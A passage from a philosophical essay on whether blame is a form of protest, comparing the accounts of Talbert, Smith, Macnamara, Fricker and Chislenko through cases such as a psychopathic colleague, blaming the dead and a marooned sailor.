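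Macnamara also objects to how Talbert's account treats unspoken resentment. Talbert explains the aim of protest by the protester's intentions, which makes sense for things people say aloud. But people don't decide to feel resentment as a means to an end, so it is odd to explain the feeling by their purpose. She prefers to explain it by its function. Past resentment often led wrongdoers to feel guilty and make amends, which helped hold communities together, and such communities teach people to care about the things that make them resentful. She thinks the function of resentment is to get a response from the wrongdoer, whatever the person who feels it may want, just as a stapler is for fastening paper even when someone uses it to prop a door open.

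The objection to Talbert's talk of aims is fair. He would do better to say that resentment rejects a claim because of what the resentment represents, which doesn't require anyone to choose to reject it. But the point about function seems to prove less than Macnamara needs. The function of a smoke alarm is to get people out of a building. An alarm set off by smoke in an empty house won't get anyone out, but it isn't a false alarm. Resentment could likewise have the function of making wrongdoers feel guilty and still be an accurate response to a wrongdoer who can't feel guilt.

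Talbert draws a similar contrast in reply to Bernard Williams, who thought that blame works like advice given afterwards. Advice has to recommend something the person could have done, so "I can't" defeats it. If blame were advice, it would be futile for Ruth to tell Martin that he ought to have kept quiet, since nothing in his outlook could have led him to. But we can also use "ought" to say what someone deserves or what a person of good will would have done. Ruth can use it in that sense to protest that she deserved better. On Talbert's view, the reasons that matter most for blame are the ones the victim and her sympathisers recognise, and whether the wrongdoer could have recognised them too is secondary.

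### Accountability and the aliens on the grass

Watson accepts some of this but stops short of blame. He distinguishes two kinds of responsibility, which Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*. A person is responsible for an act in the first sense, attributability, if it expresses who he is and where he stands on questions of value. He is responsible in the second sense, accountability, if it is fair to impose sanctions on him for the act. Watson holds that psychopaths are responsible only in the first sense. They can be cruel, but he thinks we can't intelligibly hold them to moral demands, because they lack the capacity for mutual recognition. Talbert sides with Scanlon and Angela Smith, who think a person is accountable for cruelty if it is attributable to him.

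Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, adds answerability to attributability and accountability as a third kind of responsibility. He argues that Scanlon conflates answerability with attributability and ignores the importance of accountability. He thinks that psychopaths lack the empathy needed to accept the invitation he finds in blame. Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, responds that the competence requirements Shoemaker uses to separate the three kinds have less support than he supposes.

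To show what it is like to lack the relevant capacity, Shoemaker imagines aliens who believe it is wrong to walk on grass. Human beings can't see anything in the grass that could make this wrong. If an alien resented you for crossing a lawn, you would probably think the resentment was out of place, since you couldn't perceive whatever the alien was sensitive to. A psychopath seems to be in the same position in relation to you, so if your inability excuses you, his should excuse him too.

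Levy uses a very similar case, in which plants can be harmed in a way that matters morally but we don't know it. We are then causally responsible for many moral harms, but Levy says that we don't flout a moral requirement or challenge the plants' standing, because we don't grasp the requirement and our ignorance isn't our fault. This is the simplest form of the quality-of-will objection, which holds that people who lack moral understanding show no ill will for anyone to resent.

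Talbert replied to Shoemaker in *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths* (2012) and discussed Levy's plants a year later. He agrees that we aren't blameworthy in Levy's example, but thinks Levy has misidentified the excuse. We are excused because we don't know that walking on plants hurts them. Presumably we do know that pain is a reason not to do something. A psychopath knows that he is causing pain but lacks this moral principle. To test whether this ignorance excuses him, we would have to imagine someone who knows that each step causes a plant severe pain and thinks that this doesn't matter. Talbert says that such a person would be open to resentment from the plant, if it could feel any, or from someone who cared about it.

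We can divide the case of the aliens in the same way. If the aliens know something about grass that we don't, we have the ordinary excuse of ignorance until they tell us. If they are mistaken, and nothing we do to grass can wrong it, their resentment is unfitting. Neither verdict relies on our lack of moral sensitivity as an excuse. But if the aliens are right and have told us what our feet do to the grass, and we carry on because we can't see why it matters, Talbert has to say that we are blameworthy.

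Many people will find that hard to believe, though this may be because they don't really imagine that the aliens are right. It is much easier to accept if the grass feels pain, since we know what pain is and why anyone would want to avoid it, than if the harm is of a kind we cannot understand as harm at all. In the second case we would have only the aliens' word that we were doing damage, and it is unclear whether we should count as knowing what we did. This is a difficulty for Talbert's distinction between ignorance of the facts and ignorance of morality, but it doesn't obviously help the psychopath, who knows from his own case what pain is.

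### Sincere moral error

Most people who do wrong without realising it are not psychopaths but people with mistaken moral views. Gideon Rosen has argued that very few of them are blameworthy. As Talbert presents it, Rosen's argument assumes that someone who doesn't know he is doing wrong is blameworthy only if his ignorance is his own fault. It can be his fault only if it came from earlier carelessness about what to believe, and that carelessness must itself have been knowing or have resulted from earlier knowing wrongdoing. So every blameworthy act traces back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. Since we can rarely be confident that this happened, we can rarely be confident in blaming anybody.

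One of Rosen's examples is Bill, who tells his wife a self-serving lie. Bill knows that lying to her is wrong, but because of a defective upbringing he sincerely believes that moral considerations can be outweighed, and that his own interests matter more this time. Rosen thinks Bill's wife should conclude that she can't fault him for acting on this belief, since it isn't his fault that he holds it.

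Rosen holds that Bill is open to resentment only if he played the right sort of part in becoming someone who favours lying. Talbert rejects that condition. Bill may not be responsible for coming to think this way, but he does, and he lied because of it. His wife has discovered that he is willing to set aside her interest in not being deceived whenever it is inconvenient to him. She has good reason to be hurt and offended by that, and to protest that her interests ought to count for more, however he came to think otherwise.

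William FitzPatrick tried to resist Rosen's conclusion less drastically, but Talbert thinks the attempt fails. FitzPatrick's example is Mr Potter, the rich man in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid and hopes its loss will ruin George. Suppose Potter sincerely thinks this is permissible. FitzPatrick says his ignorance is still his fault, because he could reasonably have been expected to reflect on his views but was too arrogant and lazy to do so. Neil Levy answers that Potter gives other people's views all the attention he thinks they deserve. Potter doesn't see his arrogance as a vice, so he has no reason he could recognise to correct it. Levy concludes that we can't reasonably expect him to change, and that blaming him is therefore unfair.

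Talbert agrees with Levy about what we can expect of Potter but denies that it matters. George may accept that nothing in Potter's outlook could have led him to return the money. But George need not regard what Potter did as unobjectionable, because that would mean conceding that his own welfare isn't important. He is entitled to insist that his welfare is important, and to see Potter's rejection of this as ill will. Moral ignorance of this sort is often one side of a disagreement about how much someone counts, and the victim objects to that very disagreement.

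If this is right, we should blame people less the closer their mistaken views come to ones we can respect. Talbert illustrates this with Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, whose admirers say he fought out of loyalty to Virginia. If Lee had been moved only by racial hatred and a wish to preserve slavery, he might have been just as sincere in thinking he was right, but his sincerity would excuse him very little. Talbert therefore suspects that when "he thought he was doing the right thing" does work as an excuse, it works because we have some sympathy with what the person thought.

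Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested how people react to such a case, using the philosopher Susan Wolf's story of JoJo. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up admiring his father and as an adult has people tortured on a whim. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, since his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. Students at Bowling Green State University read versions of the story and rated how blameworthy JoJo was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood. It fell to 4.77, still above the midpoint, when the story included his upbringing by his father in a country cut off from the outside world.

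This result doesn't clearly support either side. The students did blame someone who had never had access to better values, as Talbert would expect. But they blamed him less, and Talbert's view doesn't obviously explain why, since JoJo's acts express the same contempt for his victims in both versions. Perhaps some of the students doubted that he was so ignorant. A survey can also only show whom people blame, and they might be wrong to blame them.

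### The condition that Talbert keeps

Talbert thinks only some of the things that hurt us are fitting targets of blame. If a wild animal had injured George, Talbert says, its behaviour would not have expressed a rejection of his importance, because it makes no sense to attribute to the animal the judgment that his injuries don't matter. He allows that animals may be sensitive to reasons in some way, but their behaviour doesn't have the same significance for us as that of beings who make richer evaluative judgments across more of their lives. For the same reason, Psychlops isn't a fitting target of blame, although it can make one or two judgments about food.

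So the act must come from the target's judgments about reasons. That excludes compulsive behaviour, even in someone who is otherwise able to decide what to do. The person must also usually know what he is doing to the victim. Talbert mentions parents who forget that a child is in the back of a hot car. Sometimes the forgetting may show a lack of concern, but many of these parents seem to have cared for the child as much as anyone could ask, and their forgetting doesn't show that they thought the child unimportant. Talbert is much more willing to blame someone who foresees an injury and thinks it doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists him among those who require a wrongdoer to be aware of the features that make his act wrong, but not to be aware that it is wrong.

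A psychopathic Martin easily meets this condition. He knew what the leak would do to Ruth, considered that only so far as it affected him, and decided the leak was worth it. It is less clear whether a small child who bites his sister to get a toy meets the condition. He wants the toy, sees how to get it, and may even know that biting hurts, but he makes few judgments about what is worth doing. Talbert doesn't say exactly when someone makes enough of these judgments for protest to be fitting.

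## Smith's account and the audience of protest

Talbert thinks that Ruth can protest against a psychopathic Martin without wanting an answer from anyone. Angela Smith, in *Moral Blame and Moral Protest* (2013), also treats blame as protest, but she thinks that protesters seek an answer. It could come from someone other than the wrongdoer, such as Ruth's colleagues or anyone else who can see that Martin wronged her. Smith therefore seems to keep what is plausible in the communicative view of blame without exempting wrongdoers who can't reply. Whether she succeeds depends on whose answer blame seeks, and on what she can say about cases where nobody can give one.

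### Smith's definition

Macnamara quotes the definition in full. Applied to Ruth and Martin, it comes to this. When Ruth blames Martin, she:

1. judges that he is blameworthy, meaning that he has attitudes that impair his relations with other people;
2. changes her own attitudes, intentions and expectations towards him;
3. makes these changes as a way of protesting against the moral claim implicit in what he did, that is, of registering the claim and challenging it; and
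4. implicitly seeks some moral acknowledgement, from Martin "and/or" from others in the moral community.

Smith doesn't think that judging someone blameworthy amounts to blaming them, because people sometimes admit that a man is blameworthy but add that they can't bring themselves to blame him. J. J. C. Smart identified blame with a kind of grading, which a person can do without any feeling, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers have resisted this idea. In the draft lecture *Minimalist Blame*, Fricker (2025) agrees with Smith but thinks that judgments of fault without blame are rare. Her example is a passenger trying to read on a crowded bus who notices in passing that a man has failed to give up his seat to someone who needs it more, and does nothing further with that judgment. If she told the man that he was at fault but that she wasn't blaming him,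 he would be right not to believe her.

Smith explains blameworthiness by the wrongdoer's attitudes and how they affect his relations with others. This avoids the circularity of explaining blame by a judgment that someone deserves blame. On her account, someone without moral competence can therefore be blameworthy. Ruth can't have a normal friendship with a man who gives her interests no weight, whether or not he could ever come to see that they matter. Macnamara accordingly lists Smith, along with Scanlon and Talbert, among those who reject the view that psychopaths aren't morally responsible agents.

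### What Smith adds to Scanlon

The judgment and the change of attitude closely follow Scanlon's view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Portmore's *A Comprehensive Account of Blame* (2019) quotes Scanlon as holding that to blame a person is to take your relationship with him "to be modified", and therefore to drop or change some of the intentions and expectations that normally go with it. Friends normally enjoy each other's company, hope that things go well for each other and feel free to confide in each other. After the leak, Ruth may stop confiding in Martin and stop caring whether he does well. On Scanlon's view, she blames him if she does this because she has seen that his attitude to her has already damaged the friendship. She can blame him in this way without being angry or saying anything.

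Smith complains, in a passage Macnamara quotes, that Scanlon's kind of blame lacks "any even implicit attempt to communicate" to the wrongdoer that one repudiates what she did. This kind of blame also doesn't invite the wrongdoer to repair the damage. Ruth could treat Martin like a bank that had lost her money and take her business elsewhere, which might be sensible but wouldn't challenge what he did.

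Suppose that two of Martin's colleagues hear about the leak and both stop having lunch with him. The first has concluded that he is bad at keeping secrets, and she wants to protect her own. The second stops because having lunch with him as usual would suggest that what he did to Ruth was all right. Both have changed their intentions towards him in the same way, and both are responding to his attitudes, but on Smith's account only the second blames him, because only she is protesting.

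Another example makes a similar point: a loving mother believes that her son has done something terrible and desperately wishes that he hadn't, but she doesn't blame him at all. Fricker takes the example from Cameron Boult, who credits it to Smith and uses it against George Sher's view that blame combines a belief that someone acted badly with a desire that he hadn't. The mother may well change her expectations of her son too. She might stop lending him money and visit him more often. If so, the example is also a problem for the view that blame is just a change of attitude based on a judgment of fault. Smith can say that the mother isn't protesting.

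In a passage that Fricker quotes, Smith says that protest "need not be outwardly expressed in any way" and doesn't have to take the form of resentment or any other reactive attitude. So the colleague who skips lunch can blame Martin coolly. This is an advantage over accounts that identify blame with resentment, but it means that Smith has to explain blame mainly through the idea of protest and what she thinks protest seeks.

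### Whose acknowledgement?

Whether Smith's account answers the communication argument depends on how we read the words "and/or". If blame always seeks the wrongdoer's acknowledgement, and sometimes other people's as well, then Ruth seeks something from a psychopathic Martin that he can't give her. A defender of the communication argument can then say that she has addressed someone who isn't eligible to be addressed. Smith would have told us something new about what blame expresses, but not about whom it is proper to blame. But if other people's acknowledgement can be enough, Ruth may blame Martin while wanting only her colleagues to recognise that he wronged her, so they need to be morally competent but he doesn't.

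Smith clearly intends the more permissive reading. She says that blame primarily seeks acknowledgement from the wrongdoer and can secondarily seek recognition from the wider community, and she allows that it can have the second aim without the first. People today blame the slaveholders of the American South without hoping for a response from them. Smith says these people want the moral community to go on acknowledging the horrible wrongs that slaveholders did to some of its members.

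This is a problem for Smith's criticism of Scanlon. If people can blame slaveholders without trying to communicate with them, Scanlon's account can't be at fault for not requiring blamers to try to communicate with the wrongdoer. Macnamara notices the tension but doesn't pursue it. Smith could answer that blamers on Scanlon's account needn't communicate with anyone, whereas on hers they always seek acknowledgement from somebody. That would save the criticism but make it less intuitive, because the problem when Ruth treated Martin like a bank seemed to be that she had nothing more to say to *him*.

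Macnamara makes a more general objection to the permissive reading. Almost everyone who writes about blame agrees that to blame people is to hold them responsible, and holding someone responsible seems to be an interaction between the blamer and the wrongdoer. It would be odd if Ruth could hold Martin responsible by communicating only with people who had done nothing wrong.

Blaming someone who cannot reply seems less odd if we distinguish the target of blame from its audience. Suppose an inquiry concludes that a surgeon, now dead, was responsible for the deaths of several patients through his contempt for them. The finding is about the surgeon, but the inquiry publishes it for the families and the hospital. If the hospital then takes his name off a ward, it seems to hold him responsible without addressing him, even if one objects that the inquiry itself only *found* him responsible.

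Talbert thinks protest needs neither the wrongdoer nor the wider community as its audience. On his view, the prisoners in the camp needed no audience beyond themselves and the people who suffered with them. A prisoner who tells another that this is murder isn't informing him of anything, and she may not be waiting for him to agree. Smith can accommodate many such cases, because fellow prisoners are members of the moral community and their acknowledgement counts. The two accounts differ only when the protester has nobody to turn to or wants nothing from the people around her. Talbert says she can still protest. Macnamara thinks he is then wrong to call the protest communication, because communication seeks some kind of reply. That seems right, but Talbert could give up the description without losing anything important.

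### Blame that nobody expresses

Suppose that Ruth resents Martin and never tells anyone. Smith can explain this better than Talbert, who appeals to the protester's aims. On Macnamara's reading, Smith holds that blame "embodies a desire" for acknowledgement. People have many desires that they never act on, so Ruth can want an apology without asking for one.

Her desire for acknowledgement may conflict with her other desires. Her colleagues can't acknowledge what Martin did unless they know about it, and to tell them she would have to reveal that she is ill, which she has tried to avoid from the beginning. She might wish that everyone knew how he had treated her, but wish more strongly that nobody knew why it mattered. Many victims keep quiet about wrongs that they dearly want other people to recognise.

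Fricker objects that silent blame can't be protest, because an unexpressed protest isn't a protest. Eugene Chislenko has other doubts about defining blame as protest, but he defends Smith's side on this point by borrowing Macnamara's comparison with an unsent email, which is still an email. Fricker thinks the comparison fails. If a friend who was going to meet you at a demonstration messages that she will protest inwardly at home instead, you will conclude that she isn't protesting. Similarly, someone who feels loyal but never says so hasn't made an unexpressed declaration of loyalty.

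She is right about how people normally use the word "protest". But she also accepts that what we call inner protest is a real set of attitudes, and that it can be important to know that someone held firm inwardly when it was too dangerous to speak. That is enough for a protest theorist. If Ruth's resentment rejects the claim that colleagues may use her illness to get ahead, it does what Smith wants blame to do, even if "protest" is a slightly misleading name for it.

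Fricker thinks another objection is more important. We protest against a deed, such as a cruel joke, but we blame the person who did it, so blaming and protesting can't be the same thing. This objection works against anyone who simply equates the two, but Smith's definition covers both the person and the deed. Ruth changes her attitude to Martin, and by doing so she challenges what his act implied. Fricker says that people often protest by blaming someone out loud, and Smith could say much the same about unspoken blame.

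### Blaming the dead

Suppose instead that Martin dies in an accident before Ruth finds out what he did. Portmore argues that Scanlon's account can't explain how people blame the dead, because it seems clear that we can blame them without taking our relationship with them to have changed or altering our intentions towards them. The objection isn't decisive in Ruth's case. She may now think quite differently of her friendship with Martin, and if she had agreed to speak at his memorial, she may decide not to. But it is hard to see what relationship anyone living has with a slaveholder who died in 1850, or which intentions towards him they could alter.

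Smith has more to say about both cases. A community can forget or excuse a wrong long after everyone involved has died, and people who blame the slaveholders resist this. Ruth might have a similar reason to care what others think of Martin. If a colleague praises his loyalty at the memorial and everyone nods, they seem to her to be endorsing a view of his life in which what he did to her doesn't count. In blaming him, she seeks an acknowledgement from them that they could give.

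Macnamara has to say that the dead are ineligible for blame, since they can't respond to anything. But she suggests why blaming them for what they did while alive seems entirely appropriate. Blame looks backwards, by representing someone as having shown ill will, and forwards, by seeking a response from him. When we blame the dead, the backward-looking part is still accurate. She also warns against relying too much on our intuitions about such cases, since in standard cases anyone who could show ill will can also respond to blame.

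The first of these replies seems to concede a lot. If blaming the dead seems appropriate because the blame accurately represents their ill will, then blaming a psychopath should seem appropriate too, provided that his act showed ill will. Macnamara could deny that it did. She says that the dead were once responsible agents, capable of the kind of ill will that resentment attributes to them, and she may think that a psychopath never was. But then the quality of his will excludes him, rather than his inability to reply, since the dead can't reply either. Talbert and his critics have already argued about whether a psychopath shows ill will, and considerations about communication don't settle that question.

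### A victim with no possible audience

Imagine a sailor whose shipmates leave her on an uninhabited island so that they will have more water. She watches their boat sink in a storm. Nobody else will ever know what happened, and she can expect to die on the island. She bitterly resents them for choosing her as the one to leave behind.

The sailor surely blames them, and it is hard to see what mistake she could be making. Smith might say that she wants someone to acknowledge the wrong, even though nobody can. People do want things they know they can't have, such as a kind word from a parent who has died. So the sailor's situation isn't a direct counterexample to Smith's account.

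Macnamara points out that the desires built into emotions don't usually depend on what is available, which makes it harder for Smith to explain why blame sometimes seeks acknowledgement only from the community. Fear makes us want to run from a charging gorilla even when running is the worst thing to do. Similarly, if blame includes a desire for the wrongdoer's acknowledgement, people who blame slaveholders should have that desire too, however hopeless it is. Smith could reply that the desire does adjust to what is available. But then the sailor, who can't get acknowledgement from anyone, shouldn't want it, and on Smith's definition she wouldn't be blaming her shipmates. If the desire doesn't adjust, it is unclear why blame would ever seek acknowledgement from the community alone.

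Talbert's account doesn't have this difficulty. The act implied something false about the sailor, and by resenting it she rejects that implication. She can refuse to think of herself as someone to be left behind even if no one agrees with her.

Smith could say nearly the same if she separated the two things her definition joins, rejecting a claim and wanting others to acknowledge that one was right to reject it. Macnamara mentions passages in which Smith seems to treat protest and communication as separate aims of blame, perhaps with protest as the more important. On this reading, the sailor's blame succeeds as protest and lacks only the acknowledgement that protesters usually want. Macnamara says her argument survives either way, because if blame has any communicative aim, the addressee's capacity to respond is relevant. It is certainly relevant to whether that aim can succeed. But a person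 can act with two aims when only one is achievable, and doing so doesn't mean she misunderstands what she is doing.

If Smith accepts that blame doesn't have to seek acknowledgement, she needs another explanation of why victims so often want it. The implied claim may already provide one. A claim that other people accept can affect how they treat the victim, so anyone who rejects it normally has a reason to want others to reject it too. The sailor has no such reason, because there is nobody left to treat her badly.

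### What resentment is for

Macnamara replies to Smith as she does to Talbert, by appealing to the function of resentment, which she takes to be getting an answer from the wrongdoer. She uses a theory on which an effect is a thing's function if earlier things of that kind had the effect often enough, and if this helps explain why such things still exist. Hearts make noise and pump blood, but their function is to pump blood, because hearts wouldn't exist now if earlier ones hadn't pumped it.

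Macnamara draws on psychological research about faces to show that resentment meets the first condition. Basic emotions such as fear and anger have characteristic facial expressions, which affect people who see them. Expressions of distress often arouse sympathy, and angry faces frighten people. Fear can also spread from one person to another, so that both see their surroundings as dangerous. Macnamara thinks guilt is related to resentment in the same way. If Ruth resents Martin and he comes to feel guilty, they both see what he did as wrong. She admits that researchers haven't specifically tested whether resentful faces make wrongdoers feel guilty, and relies on everyday experience for this claim. People often respond to resentment with more resentment, but when it is justified and they aren't too defensive, they sometimes feel guilty.

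For the second condition, Macnamara relies on the role of guilt and amends in holding communities together. That history is speculative but plausible enough. If it is right, resentment has its function as a kind of emotion, and so has it in every case, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. The sailor's resentment therefore has the function of getting her drowned shipmates to admit their fault, even if she has no thought of their doing so. Macnamara can then agree with Talbert about people's aims and with Smith about their desires, because her view requires only one sense in which resentment always seeks a reply from the wrongdoer.

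Portmore doubts that all blame has a function. He imagines a woman who privately blames herself for a long-ago misdeed and dies seconds later. He says that her blame, unlike a mousetrap in a world without mice, doesn't seem to lack anything. He is arguing against the view, which he attributes to Smith among others, that something counts as blame because of its function. The example is less of a problem for Macnamara. She can accept that the woman's self-blame did nothing, because her account requires only that it share a history with other instances of blame.

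Macnamara makes a more important concession to Smith. She agrees that resentment also seeks an answer from the wider community, and thinks this is a second function, because communities maintain their norms partly by joining in when someone condemns a wrong. She compares resentment to an open letter, which has an addressee but is there for everyone to read. A critic might suggest that resentment has a single, more complicated function, which is to get acknowledgement from the wrongdoer or, failing that, from others. Macnamara answers that we normally say a thing with two useful effects has two functions, as a claw hammer is for both driving nails and pulling them out. We would need a reason to think that the complicated function explains why resentment exists better than two simple ones do, and she doesn't think anyone has given one.

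She may well be right, but two functions are enough for the protest theorist. Someone can sensibly use a claw hammer to drive in one nail even if another is stuck too firmly for it to pull out. People write open letters to ministers who will never read them, and even to the dead, and no one thinks they have misunderstood what an open letter is. Macnamara could insist that a letter to a dead man has an ineligible addressee, but this wouldn't show that writing it was wrong or that what it said about him was inaccurate. So even if resentment always has the function of reaching the wrongdoer, it doesn't follow that we should blame only people we could reach.

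### Fricker on face-to-face blame

Fricker also thinks that blame is basically something one person says to another, but she doesn't claim that every instance seeks a reply from the wrongdoer. *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) starts from the simplest case. Your neighbours promised to walk your dog while you were away but didn't, and you let them know, with some feeling, that they were at fault. Fricker calls this Communicative Blame and argues that its point is to make them feel remorse, by which she means a painful understanding of the wrong they have done. Being sorry only because you now refuse to water their plants is not remorse in this sense. If things go well, they come to see the matter more as you do and behave better next time, though you may learn from their answer that you were being unfair.

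This kind of blame can reach some people who previously saw no reason to act differently. Fricker takes the explanation from Bernard Williams. You treat the wrongdoer as if he already recognised the reason. Because he wants your respect, your disapproval gets him to consider it, and he may come to recognise it. That could well work on the obtuse Martin, if he cares what Ruth thinks of him. A psychopath who cared only about his reputation might learn to hide what he did, but it is hard to see how he would come to feel remorse.

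Fricker then explains other kinds of blame as derived from this one. Suppose she and a friend hear on the news that French lorry drivers are likely to strike because pay talks have failed. Her friend blames the union leaders and she blames the management. Neither of them is upset, and neither is speaking to anyone in France. But Fricker thinks she is making, on the drivers' behalf, an accusation they would be entitled to make. She is also trying to bring her friend's moral understanding, instead of the management's, closer to her own. If she had been alone and kept the thought to herself, it would still have been blame, because people can withhold any kind of communication. One reason she gives for withholding it is that the wrongdoer will never understand.

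Fricker's view is much more accommodating than Macnamara's. Her conversation about the lorry drivers comes close to what Smith had in mind when she said that blame may seek only the community's acknowledgement. Smith, however, includes both audiences in her definition, while Fricker starts with the wrongdoer and explains how others can take his place. Fricker's account is in some ways more satisfying, because she explains why the wrongdoer's acknowledgement should be primary. But if blame that derives from the face-to-face kind is still blame, the derivation gives us no reason to think that Ruth is wrong to blame someone who could never answer.

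Fricker would probably exempt a psychopathic Martin for another reason. In *What's the Point of Blame?* she says that people are blameworthy only if we could reasonably expect them to have understood the moral significance of what they did. This is the familiar objection about fairness, which doesn't depend on blame being communicative. Talbert answers it by denying that blame depends on what we can expect of someone.

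In the 2025 draft Fricker is more doubtful that the various things people call blame have a common essence. She now offers Communicative Blame as the kind we ought to practise. She argues that it communicates a judgment that finds fault with someone, made from what she calls the Active Accusatory Stance. This is a loose collection of dispositions, such as being ready to confront the culprit, to avoid him or to ask him how he could have done it. She used to think that Communicative Blame needed some emotion to get the wrongdoer's attention, but now thinks that accusation stings without it. She points out that someone who reads about a distant country can blame its king, rather than its prime minister, for its corruption without feeling much about either.

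Blame of this kind does call for a reply. Fricker says that it comes with an RSVP, a phrase she borrows from Darwall, although the blamer issues the invitation only if she speaks. If Ruth accuses Martin silently and he never notices, Fricker thinks that Ruth's attitude may be largely "a waste of energy", because it can't lead to any shared understanding. Fricker is also critical of styles of blaming that don't even aim at such understanding, and asks what good they do. That is a reasonable question about a practice, but the answer doesn't tell us whether the blame is fitting, because a person who wastes energy on an accusation may still be accusing the right person of the right thing.

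### Protest that stings

Theorists of blame have borrowed the word "protest" from politics, where protesters usually want somebody to listen. Calling blame a protest might therefore seem to bring back the demand for a reply under another name. Henry Krahn's work gives this suspicion some support. His essay for the Blog of the APA, *What Accountability-Seeking Protest Can Tell Us About Democracy* (2026), discusses protests that aim to hold particular wrongdoers accountable, such as those in Serbia after the Novi Sad railway station collapsed. He thinks they resemble what he calls reproof between individuals. If you cheat on your partner and I give you the cold shoulder, I am sending you the message that you did wrong and ought to act differently. The unpleasantness of the treatment helps to convey that message, perhaps better than words could.

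On Krahn's view, a blockade or a broken window can work in the same way. He doesn't think this justifies every such action. The protesters must be responding to a real wrong and acting in good faith, and what they do must be recognisable as reproof, which rules out most vigilantism and anything too extreme or prolonged. He adds that people who hold others accountable can regard them as fellow members of the moral community who might learn from the experience, rather than as enemies.

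Reproof needs a target who can understand it. If Ruth snubs a psychopathic Martin, he will notice that she is avoiding him and may find it inconvenient, but he won't learn what was wrong with telling the manager. So the communication argument seems right for this kind of protest. A wrongdoer who understands the message but ignores it is a different case, because Krahn's protesters can send a message without getting a satisfactory reply.

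But Krahn presents this as only one kind of protest. He points out that someone who sits in a tree may just want to stop people from cutting it down, and that people who stage a die-in may want to dramatise the harm a policy does. Neither needs to be sending a moral message to a wrongdoer. Ruth could also tell her colleagues that Martin had no right to do what he did. They would then be her audience, so Martin's inability to understand her wouldn't matter.

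His inability still affects how she may treat him. If she deliberately makes things unpleasant for Martin, she can't justify it as a way of getting through to him. She could say she does it for the benefit of onlookers, but then she would be using his discomfort to tell them something she could have told them directly. She needs no such justification to resent what he did or to say plainly that it was wrong.

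## Protest without blame

Ruth can say that Martin had no right to pass on what she told him, even if he will never understand why. Talbert and Smith would count this protest as blame. But someone might join Ruth in rejecting what the leak falsely implied about her and still think that a man who could never have seen what was wrong isn't blameworthy. If that position makes sense, protest can be fitting where blame is not. Then an argument for protesting against a psychopath's conduct would not be enough to show that we should blame him.

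### Chislenko's counterexamples

Eugene Chislenko accepts that people can protest inwardly. But in *Blame and Protest* (2019) he argues that the protest view fails anyway, because the word "protest" doesn't capture what is distinctive about blame.

Contempt is one of his counterexamples. Suppose that Priya, who works with Ruth and Martin, hears about the leak and decides that Martin is a worm. She doesn't want him to apologise, and she wouldn't argue with him, because she thinks his opinions of other people aren't worth contradicting. Most of us would say she blames him. But to protest against what someone does, you normally have to take him seriously enough to oppose him, and Priya no longer does. In *Blaming Appropriately*, Moskalik allows for blame of roughly this kind. She thinks attitudes of ill will can be blaming attitudes, since they recognise that the wrongdoer acted as an agent,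 but that they aren't respectful, since they don't engage with his capacity for moral understanding.

Unexpressed blame can raise a similar problem, even if inner protest is possible. An old man may still blame his brother for selling the family farm forty years ago. He thinks about it a few times a year, with more weariness than anger, and has no wish to set the record straight. "Protest" seems too energetic a word for what he feels.

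A protest theorist could answer that Priya and the old man do protest in a broader sense, because neither accepts what was done. Chislenko replies that this broader sense also covers people who need not be blaming anybody, such as a mother who grieves over her son's crime or a historian who patiently corrects a slander against someone long dead. So broadening the notion of protest to include the blame that a narrow notion misses also brings in a good deal that isn't blame.

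His other challenge comes from nonviolent resistance in the tradition of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whose followers, he thinks, characteristically protest without blaming. King wrote in *Stride Toward Freedom* (1958) that the nonviolent resister attacks the evil and not the people who happen to be doing it. Someone who sits down at a segregated lunch counter is clearly protesting against both the rule and the waitress's refusal to serve her. But she may see the waitress as another person whom segregation has damaged, and bear her no grudge.

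Chislenko concludes that blame and protest are related in practice rather than by definition, in that in many cases we should try to replace blame with protest. His later paper *Causal Blame* (2021) clarifies what he thinks we would be giving up. He argues that blaming a person is more like blaming faulty brakes for a crash than philosophers suppose, because both involve attending to something as a cause. On that view, the woman at the lunch counter may well blame the segregation laws, though she doesn't blame the waitress.

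### What Smith and Talbert can reply

Chislenko's dilemma would refute the view that blame is only protest, but Smith's definition also requires a judgment that the person is blameworthy and a change of attitude towards that person. She can therefore accept the broad notion of protest, because the other conditions exclude the historian and the woman at the lunch counter. Priya meets those conditions because she judges Martin blameworthy and will no longer deal with him as if what he did were acceptable. Smith still needs the idea of protest to explain why the loving mother doesn't blame her son.

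This reply seems right but incomplete, because some protesters satisfy Smith's definition and still deny that they blame anyone. Suppose a civil rights campaigner judges a shopkeeper to be at fault for turning away Black customers. She stops buying from him in protest and hopes he will admit he was wrong, but she says she doesn't blame him and would happily have dinner with him tomorrow. Smith can answer that this is blame without resentment, which her account allows. Chislenko would probably suspect Smith of making blame look nicer than it is. In *The whitewashing of blame* (2024), he complains that several well-known defences of blame play down its morally problematic features, for instance by treating it as appropriate by definition or as little more than a wish.

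Whether to call the campaigner's attitude blame is partly a dispute about a word. Talbert can mostly stay out of it, since he needs only the claim that some blame is protest. But his case for blaming psychopaths still depends on how protest and blame are related. It can be put like this:

1. A psychopath's act expresses the judgment that his victim's interests don't count.
2. It is fitting to protest against conduct that expresses such a judgment.
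3. To protest against someone's conduct in this way is to blame him. *(Nonviolent resisters seem to be counterexamples.)*
4. Therefore, it is fitting to blame the psychopath.

Talbert's best defence of step 3 is that Ruth protests against a judgment she attributes to Martin. It is hard to see how she could object to his thinking so little of her without holding it against him. Talbert could add that nonviolent resisters have a special reason to avoid blame, because they often hope to win their opponents over, while Ruth has no such hope for a psychopathic Martin. That explains why the resisters avoid blame, but step 3 implies that they couldn't protest without blaming. So the examples give us reason to doubt step 3, even if they don't show what Ruth should feel.

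### Pereboom on protest without desert

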